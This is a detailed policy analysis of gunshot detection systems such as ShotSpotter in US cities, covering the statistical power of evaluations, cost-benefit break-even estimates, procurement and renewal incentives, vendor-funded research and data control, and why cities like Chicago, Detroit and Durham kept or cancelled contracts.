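| 1% | 156,000 |

Kansas City's comparison area had 503 fatal and non-fatal shootings in more than seven years. Under ideal conditions, that is enough to detect a fall of about 17 percent.

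Wheeler suggests a quicker rule, under which about 160 events in each group are enough to detect a 20 percent fall. But the rule only requires the effect to be two standard errors, so a trial of that size would miss a real 20 percent fall about half the time. Comparing before-and-after changes between areas is harder still, because all four counts vary by chance. If each count averages 20 crimes, Wheeler calculates that the treated area would need about 15 fewer crimes for the change to be distinguishable from chance, even with a more lenient one-sided test.

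### Why clustering raises the numbers

Shootings aren't independent, since one can provoke another. If each initial shooting led to one retaliation, 1,500 shootings would provide only as much information as 750 independent ones. Whole districts also change for reasons unrelated to sensors, such as a new commander or a gang truce.

The second problem can outweigh everything else. Suppose a trial has ten districts and 1,500 expected shootings in each group, and each district's rate typically differs from its expected level by 20 percent for such reasons. This variation adds 2 × 0.2² ÷ 10, or 0.008, to the square of the standard error, which was 0.0014 without it. The smallest fall the trial can detect rises from 10 percent to 24 percent. However many shootings it recorded, the trial would need about 57 districts in each group to detect a 10 percent fall. Matching similar districts and adjusting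 for their earlier crime would reduce that number but wouldn't remove the problem.

Philadelphia's forecasting trial had little chance of detecting even a large fall in crime. Taylor and Ratcliffe (2020), in *Was the pope to blame?*, looked only at the predicted boxes, without the surrounding squares. In districts with marked cars, the share of shifts with a property crime in the boxes was 60 percent lower than in the comparison districts. The published rates work out to about six shifts against 15. Ignoring clustering, a trial of that size would have had roughly a 60 percent chance of detecting such a fall. Taylor and Ratcliffe estimated the chance at 14 percent using a standard formula that allows for clustering, and at 25 percent using simulations based on the trial's own data.

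The pope comes into it because his visit to Philadelphia in September 2015 kept the police from running the property crime phase for longer. Taylor and Ratcliffe calculated whether extra time or other changes would have rescued the trial:

| Design | Power, standard formula | Power, simulation |
|---|---|---|
| As run | 14% | 25% |
| Twice as long | 14% | 24% |
| 15 districts with marked cars, five without | 24% | 36% |
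| 46 districts, as if the city were the size of London | 32% | 63% |
| Patrol areas five times as large | 36% | Over 99% |
| Patrol areas 15 times as large | 85% | Over 99% |

Taylor and Ratcliffe conclude that such trials need larger areas. That is probably right, but the table may understate the value of longer trials and overstate the value of larger areas. The simulation doubled the trial's length by copying the same 90 days of data, so a district that was quiet by chance stayed quiet and the extra time added no information. The rows for larger areas assume that crime rises in proportion to area and that one car deters just as much crime in an area 15 times as large. Taylor and Ratcliffe acknowledge both assumptions.

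Adding sites can't give a trial enough statistical power if crimes at those sites are too rare. *The problem is not just sample size* (2014), by Hinkle and colleagues, makes this point about an experiment with more than 100 street blocks in three cities. According to Taylor and Ratcliffe, the experiment had less than a 10 percent chance of detecting an average drop of one call to the police per block.

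### How few deaths would pay for the sensors?

Robert VerBruggen of the Manhattan Institute puts the price of ShotSpotter at $65,000 to $90,000 per square mile a year. He values preventing a death at almost $14 million, a US Department of Transportation figure based on what people will pay to reduce small risks of dying. At those figures, the subscription pays for itself if it prevents one death a year for every 155 to 215 square miles covered.

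The table applies this to two cities. For Chicago, it uses the roughly $9 million a year the city was paying and an assumed fatality rate of 17 percent for the 2,124 shootings in covered areas in 2023.

| | Kansas City | Chicago |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths prevented per year to break even | About 0.02 | 0.64 |
| Shooting deaths per year in the covered area | About 15 | About 360 |
| Fall in deaths needed to break even | 0.11% to 0.15% | 0.18% |
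| Smallest fall a trial could reliably detect, ignoring clustering | About 35%, over seven years | About 28%, in one year with half the area switched off |

To detect a fall of 0.15 percent, a trial would need about seven million shooting deaths in each group.

Officers' time adds to the cost of the subscription. Chicago's officers spent about 75 hours a day on alerts, equal to the working time of about 14 officers. At VerBruggen's figure of $100,000 to $200,000 per officer, that time costs $1.4 million to $2.7 million a year. Including it raises the break-even point to about 0.8 deaths, still less than one.

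A harder test is whether the sensors prevent as many deaths as the same money spent on police officers. VerBruggen cites an estimate that each additional officer prevents about 0.1 homicides a year. Chicago's $9 million would have paid for 45 to 90 officers, who by that estimate would prevent 4.5 to 9 homicides a year. To match them, the sensors would have to prevent 7 to 14 times as many deaths as the first break-even figure, though still at most 2.5 percent of shooting deaths in the covered area. VerBruggen also points out that a government can't fund everything that saves a life for $14 million, since it recovers little of that value itself.

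### Who bears the burden of proof?

VerBruggen argues that studies finding no significant effect can't rule out benefits large enough to justify the price. In Kansas City, the interval for the effect on fatal shootings runs from a fall of about a quarter to a rise of almost a third, and a break-even effect is well within that range. The researchers who evaluated Durham's pilot didn't try to estimate its effect on gunshot injuries. They wrote that a 10 percent fall would be a remarkable achievement, but they could not have detected it. A city that cancels gunshot detection because "studies show it doesn't work" may be giving up a service that is worth its price.

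He is right about the statistics, but they are equally compatible with harm. If slower responses to other emergencies caused one additional death a year in Chicago, that would cancel out a break-even benefit, and no study would detect it. The argument would also justify buying almost any cheap product with a plausible story about saving lives.

Sellers claim much larger effects than the 0.2 percent fall in VerBruggen's argument, and cities can test claims of that size. SoundThinking cites an estimate of 85 lives saved a year in Chicago, about 130 times the break-even figure. For Winston-Salem, it advertises 24 percent fewer assaults and homicides and a return of $15 to $25 on every dollar. Saving 85 lives a year in Chicago would cut deaths by about a quarter, and a trial would need about 220 expected deaths in each group to detect that. If Chicago had left a randomly chosen half of the covered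 area without sensors, it would have reached that number in about 15 months, or somewhat longer allowing for clustering.

Eric Piza, who led the Kansas City and Chicago research, told Northeastern University that "none of those procedural benefits translated to any public safety gains". In Vital City he wrote that the evidence made cancelling Chicago's contract sensible. His statement about safety gains is reasonable as a verdict on the large effects that sellers advertise, but it is too strong if it means there was no benefit at all, since his intervals allow for a modest one.

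The larger the effect a seller advertises, the stronger the evidence it should have to provide, especially if it also controls much of the data. SoundThinking criticised the Justice Project for having no peer review, no statistical tests and no allowance for the seasons. Those are fair demands, but the estimate of 85 lives first appeared in a newspaper opinion article.

If a seller claims only a small benefit, the buyer can check whether each step toward it is plausible. Chicago police data cited by VerBruggen show that officers gave aid to 160 gunshot victims after alerts between January and late September 2024. Nobody had called 911 in eight of those cases, which is a rate of about 11 a year. If the alert saved one in 17 of these victims, the benefit would have matched the price of the subscription. Saving 85 lives a year would mean saving nearly two-fifths of all the victims officers aided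 after alerts, with or without a 911 call. Alerts may also have helped paramedics reach people whom officers did not treat, but 85 still looks too high. Saving one or a few lives a year is believable, and may or may not be a better use of $9 million than hiring more officers.

### Pooling cities and staggering the rollout

A trial can include more shootings by combining cities. Kansas City's covered area had about 68 a year, so 22 similar cities, each with a comparison area, would provide about 1,500 in each group within a year. Combining cities would also add more districts, which helps with clustering.

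Taylor and Ratcliffe doubt that trials across many cities are worth the effort, because running one with a single police department is hard enough and adding districts raised statistical power only modestly in their calculations. But those calculations concerned tiny patrol boxes, so they may not apply to sensors that cover whole neighbourhoods. A more serious difficulty is that police in different cities respond to alerts differently. In some, officers make a quick check from the car, while in others they search on foot and send casings for ballistic matching. An average across such cities might describe none of them, so the trial plan should group departments in advance by how they respond.

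Most cities install sensors in stages, and a lottery could decide the order. Areas still waiting would serve as the comparison, and no area would permanently go without sensors. The main objection is that the most violent areas should come first, as they did in Chicago. A city can partly address this by ranking districts by violence and drawing lots only among similar ones. But the comparison ends once every area has sensors, so the rollout has to be slow enough for the trial to record as many shootings as it needs.

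Chicago may soon be able to run such a trial. In October 2026 the mayor announced a test of a new detection system in six districts on the South and West Sides (WTTW News, *Chicago to Test New Gunshot Detection System*, 2026). If the city picked the six at random from the 12 districts that used to have ShotSpotter, the other six would be a natural comparison group. At 2023's level of violence, each group would have about 1,060 shootings a year, enough to detect a fall of about 12 percent before allowing for clustering. Political pressure could prevent such a trial. In November the city council gave the chief procurement officer 30 days to award a contract for a replacement or explain the delay (Lum, *Chicago City Council sets 30-day deadline for ShotSpotter replacement*, 2026).

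### Withholding alerts or switching sensors off

A city that already has gunshot sensors could keep them running and randomly choose which alerts to send to the police. An independent team would store the rest and check them later against 911 calls and hospital records. Because there are thousands of alerts, this design would measure effects on response times and evidence precisely. It could not measure deterrence, since nobody on the street would know which alerts officers had received.

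The ethical objection to withholding alerts is that someone may be bleeding to death at the scene. The Chicago figures give an idea of the risk. About three-quarters of more than 33,000 alerts had no matching 911 call, and officers aided a victim in eight of the cases without a call, or roughly one in 3,000. The city could release a withheld alert as soon as someone called, but help would still be delayed until then, and many people would find even that unacceptable. A milder trial would randomise the priority of alerts instead of withholding them. Durham's evaluators suggested a lower priority for alerts with only one or two shots and no call. A city could try this on a random half of such alerts to learn whether the lower priority did any harm and whether officers then reached other emergencies sooner.

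Planned switch-off periods could also test deterrence. A city would pick districts at random, turn off their sensors for, say, three months, and then turn them back on while switching off the others. It would repeat this cycle over several years so that each district had sensors on and off in every season. Chicago's shutdown settled little because the city turned off all its sensors at once. City Journal has called for more and better studies of shutdowns.

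Switching off gunshot sensors for a trial is hard to defend to people who believe they work. But there is evidence that the sensors delay responses to other emergencies, so leaving them on may also lead to deaths. If the city announces the dates, people who want to fire a gun will also know when the sensors are off, but if it doesn't, residents will rely on sensors that aren't running. Calls about gunfire fell by 22 percent in Kansas City after sensors arrived. If residents don't start calling again as soon as the sensors are switched off, results from the first weeks will look worse than they would in a city that never had sensors. Evaluators could leave those weeks out of the main comparison, provided they say so in the plan.

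## Why did public buyers sign and renew without strong evidence?

Few buyers had to show that gunshot detection reduced shootings. The system cost little compared with a police budget, grants often paid part of the bill, and an official who ended it risked blame if police later found a victim too late. Renewing was easier than switching, and the seller held much of the information a council would need to judge the system. Many buyers also wanted police to know about gunfire that nobody reports, which was a sensible reason to buy it.

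### Grants and free pilots

Outside money makes a system look cheaper than it is. In September 2025 Sacramento agreed to pay SoundThinking up to $2.65 million for five more years of ShotSpotter. The City of Sacramento's *Agreement* (2025), which contains the staff report and contract, shows that about $492,000 of the $806,000 set aside so far came from a federal policing grant. Carr's *Measuring the Effects of ShotSpotter on Gunfire in St. Louis County, MO* (2021) reports that a federal grant covered the first year of that county's two-year contract, which cost about $520,000. Pasadena, California, drew $220,500 from its asset forfeiture fund, according to the City of Pasadena's *Authorize City Manager to enter into a Contract with SoundThinking, Inc* (2025). US cities have also spent millions of dollars in federal pandemic relief on the product, according to *ShotSpotter and the Misfires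 of Gunshot Detection Technology*, a report by the anti-surveillance campaign group S.T.O.P.

A council that turns down a policing grant usually can't use the money for libraries or tax cuts, so it has less reason to refuse. Cities could still have spent most of the grant money on other kinds of policing instead of sensors. By the time a grant runs out, officers are used to the system. Sacramento's funding lasts until September 2027, almost three years before its contract ends.

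Free or short pilots can have a similar effect. Detroit first received ShotSpotter as a free pilot, according to BridgeDetroit, a local news site. Warren reports in *Detroit police will request bids to replace ShotSpotter tech* that the council approved a four-year, $1.5 million contract in 2020 and a $7 million renewal in 2022. Sacramento bought its first system in 2015 as a one-year test of effectiveness, then expanded it twice because of the pilot's "accuracy and reliability". Even if the system was accurate, that did not show that it reduced shootings.

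### A small share of the police budget

On December 2, 2026, Phoenix's council voted 8 to 1 to spend up to $6.1 million over five years on FireFLY, a rival to ShotSpotter made by Crime Gun Intelligence Technologies. That is about $1.2 million a year, or 0.1 percent of the police department's $1.1 billion budget. *Phoenix renews $6M contract for controversial gunshot detection tech* (Buchanan, 2026) describes two pieces of supporting evidence. An internal police evaluation found that response times in the targeted areas had fallen from 18 minutes to 12. A 2021 Arizona State University study gave the sensors "preliminary support" and called for a more rigorous evaluation.

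A six-minute improvement would be valuable, but the sensors may not have caused it. Phoenix added most of them as it opened two real-time crime centres, which could also have made police faster. Commander Gabriel Lopez acknowledged that too many things had changed to credit FireFLY with the fall in crime in those areas. Most published reviews cover ShotSpotter, so they can't show whether FireFLY works. Phoenix deploys 25 of its 291 sensors as needs arise, and could have tested FireFLY by choosing some of their locations by lottery.

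A low price also makes it harder to justify paying for a study. Savannah, Georgia, pays $274,458 a year to cover four square miles, according to the City of Savannah's *Authorize the City Manager to Execute a Contract* (2026). A careful evaluation could easily cost a large part of that, and with few shootings in the covered area, the city could detect only a very large effect. Cities could share the cost of a bigger trial, but each is better off if others pay for it.

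### Who takes the blame?

Detroit's council voted 5 to 4 on June 30, 2026, to extend ShotSpotter for nine months at a cost of about $2.1 million. At the same meeting, Lakesha Brooks, whose son had been shot the week before, told members, "If not for this ShotSpotter, my 7-year-old son would be dead." Police said they had found the boy because of an alert and that no other responders were there, so she may well be right.

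If officers searching for shell casings arrive late at another emergency and someone dies, that person's family will probably never learn why the officers were late, so they won't ask the council to end the contract. Council members therefore hear far more about the people the system helped than about anyone it harmed.

Chicago gave other cities a further reason to be careful about cancelling gunshot detection, because a mayor who quietly renews a contract is unlikely to face a referendum about it. Buganski (2026) reports in *Nearly a year later, Chicago still hasn't chosen a ShotSpotter successor* that families affected by gun violence demanded action on a replacement after the mayor cancelled ShotSpotter. CBS News' *Chicago voters back return of gunshot detection technology* reports that voters overwhelmingly supported bringing the technology back in November 2026.

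Officials don't always vote out of fear of blame, though. Detroit's council president, James Tate, had long supported ShotSpotter but voted against the extension because of its price.

### One supplier and little time

Dailey (2026) reports in *Detroit City Council narrowly votes to extend gunshot detection tech* that, according to Tate, the company refused to renegotiate because it was already giving Detroit a deal. The extension covers 50 square miles at about $56,000 per square mile a year, which is indeed below ShotSpotter's advertised price of $65,000 to $90,000. But the old contract expired on the day of the vote, so the council had to accept the offer or lose the service at once. Police said that ShotSpotter had been the only product of its kind when Detroit started using it. They are now considering competing proposals.

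Sacramento's council suspended competitive bidding. Staff had found one comparable rival, but it had no human reviewers, and they expected it to misidentify or miss more gunfire for about three months after installation. These are real drawbacks to switching, but they favour the existing supplier even if a rival would be better in the long run.

In January 2023, Portland, Oregon, delayed its plan to acquire ShotSpotter and chose competitive bidding instead, according to the Minneapolis Office of the City Auditor's *Overview of Municipal Evaluations on Gunshot Detection Systems* (2024). The city also surveyed residents, and in June the mayor decided not to run a pilot.

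Subscriptions make renewal the easiest choice. ShotSpotter's chief executive, Ralph Clark, borrowed the model from software companies, according to Forbes' *We're Spending Millions On This High-Tech System Designed To Reduce Gun Violence*. Under Sacramento's contract, the company sends its renewal terms about 90 days before expiration, too late to start a serious evaluation. Customers paying less than the list price can face annual increases of 5 percent. The city loses access to the service if it does nothing.

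Savannah's staff told the council that the city's three-year renewal was already in the budget and would lock in the price. Those are good reasons to choose a long contract over a short one, but they don't show whether the city needs the system. Even a city that buys the equipment may have to keep paying for it, as Phoenix does, because it needs a subscription to use the sensors it owns.

Either side can end Sacramento's contract without cause on 30 days' notice, and the city would get a refund for the unused part of the year. The contract doesn't force the city to stay, so if it does, it will be because staff prefer the system or have no ready replacement.

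### Success measured in alerts and rescues

Sacramento's staff report to the council presented alert counts as what police had achieved "as a direct result of this technology". There were 4,136 alerts between 2020 and 2024, of which 3,529 had no matching call from a resident. A firework mistaken for gunfire would count toward both figures if no resident called about it.

The report also said that, as a "national average", city residents call the police for 12 percent of the gunfire they hear. Carr cites the same figure from her earlier research with Jennifer Doleac, which covered only Washington and Oakland. That research counted ShotSpotter alerts as gunfire, so the report presented Sacramento's council with a figure based on the seller's own alerts as a general fact about how much gunfire police miss.

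In New York, SoundThinking told the comptroller that it had met the contract's 90 percent standard "a majority of the time" and that this was the main reason police considered the system essential. But false alerts raise the score, so meeting the standard is a poor reason to call the system essential.

Detroit's police chief, Todd Bettison, told the council that ShotSpotter had led to 256 arrests in a year and had potentially saved 114 shooting victims. SoundThinking's figures, reported by Dailey, show that responders gave aid to a victim after fewer than 1 percent of 24,225 alerts in 2024 and 2025, or at most about 120 people a year. The chief therefore seems to have counted nearly everyone who received aid as a life potentially saved. Most gunshot victims survive, and some of those aided would have received help through a 911 call anyway. The arrest figure also isn't compared with what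 would have happened without ShotSpotter, and the Detroit study by Kinsman and colleagues found no effect on arrests for shootings.

In Springfield, Illinois, the council and the police each seem to have assumed that somebody had checked whether the city's gunshot detection system worked. The city was considering a three-year renewal for $1.1 million, up from $643,750 in 2020 and $870,188 in 2023. Ralph Hanauer, an alderman who opposed the first contract but now supports the system, told Illinois Times, "I have to take the police at their word." The police chief, Joseph Behl, told the paper that he did not know what share of alerts had been confirmed. Asked whether the alerts had led to more gun arrests, he replied, "I don't think I've ever looked that up." In 2021 Kenny Winslow, the chief at the time, had put the confirmed share at 23 percent.

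Alderman Jennifer Notariano wanted proof that the system worked as intended. Alderman Shawn Gregory drafted an amendment committing the city to use the alert data to choose areas for clean-up and community work. On September 1 the council unanimously withdrew the renewal at the mayor's request. She said she wanted to update some of the contract's language but did not say which parts. Gardner Lara (2026) reports in *City Council to weigh ShotSpotter renewal* that the same $1.1 million renewal was due back on October 20 for debate and a possible final vote.

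### Who controls the data?

Sacramento's contract defines ShotSpotter's data, including the alerts, as SoundThinking's confidential information and trade secrets, "the value of which would be destroyed by disclosure to the public". The city may use the data for internal purposes, but nobody else may. Read literally, that would require a university to get the company's permission before studying the alerts. If the contract ends, the city loses access to the data. ICJIA notes that this can reduce competition, presumably because a city that leaves can't easily compare a new system with the old one.

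The secrecy is far from complete. The contract lets the city disclose what the law requires, but the city must first warn the company so that the company can try to block the disclosure in court. Sacramento published the contract itself, and Illinois Times obtained a list of 3,419 Springfield alerts through a records request. Police dispatch logs and case reports belong to the city, so auditors in Chicago and New York could study what officers found.

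Those records can't replace the company's own. To estimate how often the system mistakes fireworks for gunfire, or rejects real shots, an evaluator would want the recordings and the sounds that reviewers threw out. Public records requests for such material can fail, as when SoundThinking denied one in March 2024, in a letter posted by the UChicago Justice Project. Detroit's police don't know where the sensors are. Deputy chief Mark Bliss told a council committee that "it's no benefit to us to know where they are". An auditor looking for gaps in coverage would need the locations, though officers answering alerts may not.

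Detroit has a law meant to inform the public before the city buys surveillance technology. In October 2025 the Michigan Court of Appeals ruled that the city had broken it in 2022. The city had posted the required reports after the council voted to extend the first ShotSpotter contract, and only two weeks before it voted to expand the system. In May 2026 council member Mary Waters asked for a list of wrongful arrests and lawsuits involving ShotSpotter, but it still wasn't ready the day before the vote on the latest extension.

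### Research paid for by the seller

When strong evidence is missing, sellers can offer research of their own. ShotSpotter commissioned and paid for *ShotSpotter Gunshot Location System Efficacy Study* (Selby, Henderson and Tayyabkhan, 2011), which used interviews with staff at seven police agencies. The company picked the agencies, all of which had used the system for more than a year, so an agency that had tried it and dropped it would not have been in the sample. The study had no comparison group, but it concluded that ShotSpotter had saved lives and led to arrests.

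The researchers told every interviewee who was paying for the work and offered their transcripts for inspection. They reported that false alerts were users' most common complaint, yet concluded that "false positives are unrelated to efficacy". They argued that officers can easily disprove an alert because it gives a precise location. But officers in New York left 82 percent of alerts unresolved, so alerts are not generally easy to disprove.

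Selby and colleagues also wrote in the study that most customers did not correct the classification of alerts after officers had investigated them. This weakens the company's later claim of 97 percent accuracy, which depends on customers reporting errors. Customers may have become better at reporting them since 2011, but the company had early warning that many errors might go unreported.

The St. Louis County evaluation was much better designed. Carr compared the parts of one police precinct that received sensors in 2017 with the rest of the precinct, before and after installation. Reported assaults fell by about 30 percent in the covered areas relative to the rest. But police had put the sensors where gun crime was highest, so some of the fall could have been a return to normal. The figure also includes assaults without guns, which gunshot sensors have little obvious way to prevent.

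The Policing Project at New York University, which published the evaluation, had received unrestricted funding from ShotSpotter since 2018. The company had also paid it for a privacy audit, and Clark sat on the project's advisory board. The Policing Project disclosed all of this in the report and said the board had no power over the organisation. A company can't dictate a result through unrestricted funding, but an organisation that hopes for more funding may be reluctant to publish an unfavourable one. The evaluation therefore wasn't independent, though a careful buyer could use the disclosures to decide to give it less weight.

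SoundThinking has put both studies on its website, where a police chief preparing a request to the council can find them. Its representatives also spoke about the system at a council meeting when Peoria, Illinois, renewed for three years in May 2026, according to WCBU's *Peoria renews ShotSpotter subscription for another three years* (2026).

### What buyers reasonably wanted

A council can justify buying gunshot detection for the information it provides, without proof that it reduces crime. Cities buy police radios without a randomised trial, and knowing where people are firing guns has some value even if shootings don't fall. Detroit council member Renata Miller, who voted for the extension, said, "We go to sleep with gunshots, we wake up with gunshots." She said that many residents don't call 911 because they fear someone will identify them as a witness.

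Many residents of violent areas want gunshot detection. In September 2024 Chicago's council voted 33 to 14 to let the police keep ShotSpotter, and 14 of the city's 18 Black aldermen voted in favour, according to the Chicago Crusader's *Black Aldermen vote to help Chicago keep ShotSpotter*. Chicago's 8th District Council, an elected body that oversees local policing, cited a petition with nearly 2,000 signatures. Other residents of the same cities object to the surveillance or would prefer to fund violence prevention. Still, a council is doing part of its job when it buys the system because its constituents want police to respond to gunfire.

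The value of the information depends on what police would have learned anyway. The clearest figures come from the Durham pilot, as summarised by the Minneapolis Office of the City Auditor. Of 282 confirmed incidents of gunfire in the pilot area, police knew of 26 percent only because of ShotSpotter. Those alerts led to arrests in seven additional incidents and to casings or other evidence in 71. But of the 52 incidents in which someone was wounded or killed, residents reported 50 to 911, while ShotSpotter sent alerts for only 26. The system mostly told police about gunfire that hit nobody. Such alerts can still help police link guns to later crimes, but they are much less valuable than the rescue stories suggest.

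Buyers could judge such a purchase by its price per useful alert. Sacramento's new contract costs about $531,000 a year. In the previous five years the city averaged about 706 alerts a year without a matching call, so at that rate each would cost about $750. Besides officers' time, the city would pay about $1,500 to learn of each unreported shooting if half of those alerts were real gunfire, and about $5,800 if only 13 percent were. The staff report did not include the number of alerts police had confirmed, so the council could not tell which price was closer to the truth.

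## What led buyers to cancel, and what happened afterwards?

Cities mostly dropped these systems when a pilot, a grant or a budget year ended, or when a new mayor had promised to. Most had some evidence by then, but they seldom based the decision on it. Durham came closest to relying on an evaluation, but its evaluators could not tell whether the sensors reduced shootings. Several cities later looked for a similar product. In New Bedford, Massachusetts, police kept receiving alerts after the contract had expired.

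| Buyer and system | What prompted the decision | Evaluation or audit | When it appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Durham, ShotSpotter, 2024 | End of a pilot | Duke University researchers' evaluation | Just before the vote |
| New Orleans, ShotSpotter, 2026 | End of a free pilot | Legal nonprofit's analysis of dispatch records | Unclear |
| Winston-Salem, ShotSpotter | End of a grant | Mares and Buettner's study | Unclear |
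| New Bedford, ShotSpotter, 2026 | Budget squeeze | Police department's own figures | During the budget debate |
| Los Angeles, PredPol, 2020 | Pandemic budget squeeze | Inspector general's review | A year before |
| Chicago, ShotSpotter, 2024 | Election promise | Inspector general's audit | Two and a half years before |

### Pilots that ran out

A pilot is the easiest arrangement to leave, because the service stops unless the council votes to continue it. When Durham's one-year pilot ended, the council let the service lapse for about three months while Duke's Wilson Center for Science and Justice studied the results, according to INDY Week. Council member Mark-Anthony Middleton also wanted to see the data, but he voted to keep the sensors on in the meantime.

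The Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *Evaluation of Durham's ShotSpotter Installation* contained evidence that both supporters and opponents of the system could cite. Alerts without a 911 call raised the number of incidents with an arrest by 32 percent and almost doubled the number in which officers collected evidence. But when a resident had also called, an alert did not make an arrest or the recovery of evidence more likely. The researchers presented these findings in February 2024, and the council then voted 4 to 2 against a three-year contract.

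The sensors had also missed a drive-by shooting and two deadly shootings in early 2023, according to Duke Chronicle's *Durham City Council votes to end controversial ShotSpotter program* (2024). Three cases prove little, but the evaluators found no alert for half of the 52 incidents in which someone was hit. A council can reasonably turn down a contract on such evidence, though the pilot didn't prove the sensors useless, because the evaluators drew no conclusion about gun violence.

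New Orleans first dropped ShotSpotter partly because officials could not show that it reduced crime. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2025), police tried it again more than a decade later, in June 2025, in a free pilot they expected to last six months, and a spokesperson called the technology "much more advanced" than before. On March 30, 2026, police told a council committee that they were discontinuing it. New Orleans City Council's *Criminal Justice Committee Summary* (2026) records the decision but gives no reason.

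Hoodline's *ShotSpotter Flops in New Orleans* (2026) gives the fullest account of the reasons, but it is an AI-assisted summary of other outlets' reporting, so its details may be unreliable. It mentions one arrest linked to the system in eight months, a cost of about $350,000 a year to continue, and police doubts about how much the alerts added to 911 calls. Innocence & Justice Louisiana, a legal nonprofit, counted 1,399 alerts for 1,010 separate incidents, about a quarter of which led to a police report. Officers spent an estimated 932 hours on the alerts, an average of 40 minutes each.

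The number of arrests is a poor measure of whether New Orleans got its money's worth. The nonprofit identified 14 life-threatening scenes, four of which had no matching 911 call. At that rate, an alert would be the only way police learned of about six such scenes a year, at about $60,000 each. Using the value of almost $14 million per life from the break-even calculation for Chicago, the subscription would pay for itself if about one in 230 of those alerts saved someone. This leaves out officers' time, and other uses of the money might save more lives. Still, SoundThinking's chief executive, Ralph Clark, had a point in objecting that the product "is not an arrest machine", although Detroit's police chief had used arrests to argue for renewal.

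### When the grant or the budget ended

Winston-Salem had some of the best results of any city with gunshot sensors, and SoundThinking advertises a return there of $15 to $25 for every dollar spent. The police still let the contract end. The grant that paid for the system had run out, and they had never budgeted for it themselves, according to WFDD, a public radio station. The system cost nearly $250,000.

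If the advertised return is right, the city gave up benefits worth roughly $4 million to $6 million to save $250,000. That could still make sense to a police department, because the benefits go mostly to people who avoid being shot and don't appear in its budget. The department may also have doubted the estimate. Buyers have often renewed contracts despite unfavourable studies, but this city did not renew even with a favourable one.

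Grants make these systems easier to buy, but when a grant ends, a city may have to weigh the system against other spending for the first time. In Little Rock, Arkansas, a ShotSpotter extension failed by one vote. The city had relied on federal money since 2018, which Reason's *Little Rock, Arkansas, Drops Intrusive, Ineffective ShotSpotter System* describes as an important factor.

Baton Rouge's mayor and police chief saw the sensors on a trip to Washington in 2007, and the city bought them when it was "flush with cash from federal grants", according to Government Technology. It ended the $400,000-a-year contract in February 2025 amid budget cuts. The police chief at the time wasn't certain that the system had led to any arrests since he took over in late 2023, though after 18 years the department should have been able to tell him.

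The New Bedford Light (2026) reports that New Bedford dropped ShotSpotter from its budget in June 2026, after 15 years. Police had answered 791 alerts since 2021 and could not confirm 620 of them. The system had sent alerts for 71 percent of the 241 confirmed incidents it should have detected. Alerts fell from 224 in 2021 to 99 in 2025. The city paid about $160,000 a year on average, so each alert cost roughly $700 in 2021 and $1,600 in 2025.

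Police could not say why the alerts had declined, and the unconfirmed ones may include real gunfire. Their better argument was that residents had called 911 about 76 to 90 percent of confirmed shootings and shots-fired incidents. If the same range applies to the 241 incidents, residents did not report 24 to 58 of them. Even if ShotSpotter reported all of those, the city paid roughly $14,000 to $33,000 for each. The head of the police union wanted to keep the system because it gave officers an area to search for casings.

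Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol in April 2020, a year after the inspector general's inconclusive review. The police chief gave the pandemic's strain on the budget as his reason. In Chicago, police went on scoring people for three years after RAND's discouraging evaluation of their list of likely victims. The city's inspector general didn't publish an advisory on the scores until 2020, after police had ended the programme, though the inquiry may have influenced their decision.

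Other objections would remain even if the technology worked perfectly. In May 2026 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, voted to have its ShotSpotter devices disabled and removed within 90 days (Boehmer and Michal, 2026). Residents called the system inaccurate, but they and some councillors also objected to the surveillance and feared that federal authorities could get the data.

### How Chicago left ShotSpotter

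Chicago cancelled ShotSpotter because a new mayor had promised to, though a critical audit also supported the decision. The city signed a contract in 2018 for sensors in police districts mostly on the South and West Sides, according to South Side Weekly. The inspector general published the audit in 2021, but the city kept the system for three more years. Brandon Johnson promised during his mayoral campaign to end it and announced in February 2024 that he would. He called the sensors "walkie-talkies on a stick" and argued that they concentrated surveillance and aggressive policing in Black and Latino neighbourhoods, according to Hecke (2026), in *Facing City Council grilling, Johnson administration suddenly announces gunshot detection 'pilot'*.

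When Johnson made the announcement, the contract was days from expiring, and the company disputed that the contract was over. South Side Weekly reports that the city then settled on an extension under which alerts would continue until September 22, after the Democratic National Convention in August, and a transition period would last until November. By then the city would have paid a total of more than $57 million. Keeping the system through the summer and the convention made it harder for the mayor to argue that police could do without it.

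Many council members tried to stop the shutdown. One committee advanced an ordinance that would have let each alderman decide whether to keep the sensors in their ward. According to South Side Weekly, it would also have required police to collect data on accuracy, response times, arrests, casings and alerts without a 911 call. Comparing wards that kept the sensors with wards that didn't might have been more informative than switching off every sensor at once. The comparison still would not have been fair, since aldermen in the most violent wards had the most reason to keep them. The full council also voted to let police keep the system, but the mayor switched it off.

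The city had seven months between the announcement and the shutdown, but officials did not begin preparing a request for information from possible suppliers until September 2024, according to Southwest Regional Publishing (2026). One speaker at a hearing asked why they had not started earlier. The request invited ideas that included violence interrupters and support for victims as well as technology for emergency responders (City of Chicago, 2024). That breadth is sensible for reducing deaths, but it is a slow way to get new sensors.

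Nine companies submitted bids, including SoundThinking. City staff had finished assessing the technology before the autumn 2025 budget hearings, according to Hecke. In May 2026, 35 council members accused the mayor of obstructing a contract that the council had demanded nearly a year earlier, Southwest Regional Publishing reported. The mayor's office said it supported finding a replacement, but in June his allies on the council questioned whether the city needed one, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Chicago's search for ShotSpotter replacement stalls amid delays from Procurement Department* (2026).

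On October 20 the chief procurement officer, Sharla Roberts, announced the test in six districts. She wrote that it would let officials "independently evaluate vendors' claims" before making a long-term investment, according to WTTW News. Her letter arrived shortly before a hearing on the delay, and nobody from the administration attended the hearing. One alderman said the city had not consulted the police about the test.

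Three weeks later Roberts told the council that she had halted the plan after aldermen objected. The city would test several firms' products instead of one, but she gave no definite starting date, according to WTTW News' *New Survey Finds Support for Gunshot Detection System* (2026). Testing several products makes it easier to compare their accuracy but harder to measure their effect on shootings. If three firms had two districts each, each firm's area would have about 350 shootings a year at the 2023 rate. That is enough to detect a 20 percent difference between two firms' areas, before allowing for clustering. The city would still need districts without sensors to learn whether any of the products reduces shootings.

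By then, nearly 72 percent of voters had backed a replacement on November 3. In a September survey of 1,108 adults for WTTW News, 69 percent thought a gunshot detection system would probably speed up the police response to gunfire, and 52 percent thought it would probably reduce gun crime. But 59 percent also expected it to send officers to places where nobody had fired a gun. These views are compatible, but the research supports the expectations of faster responses and false alerts much better than the expectation of less gun crime.

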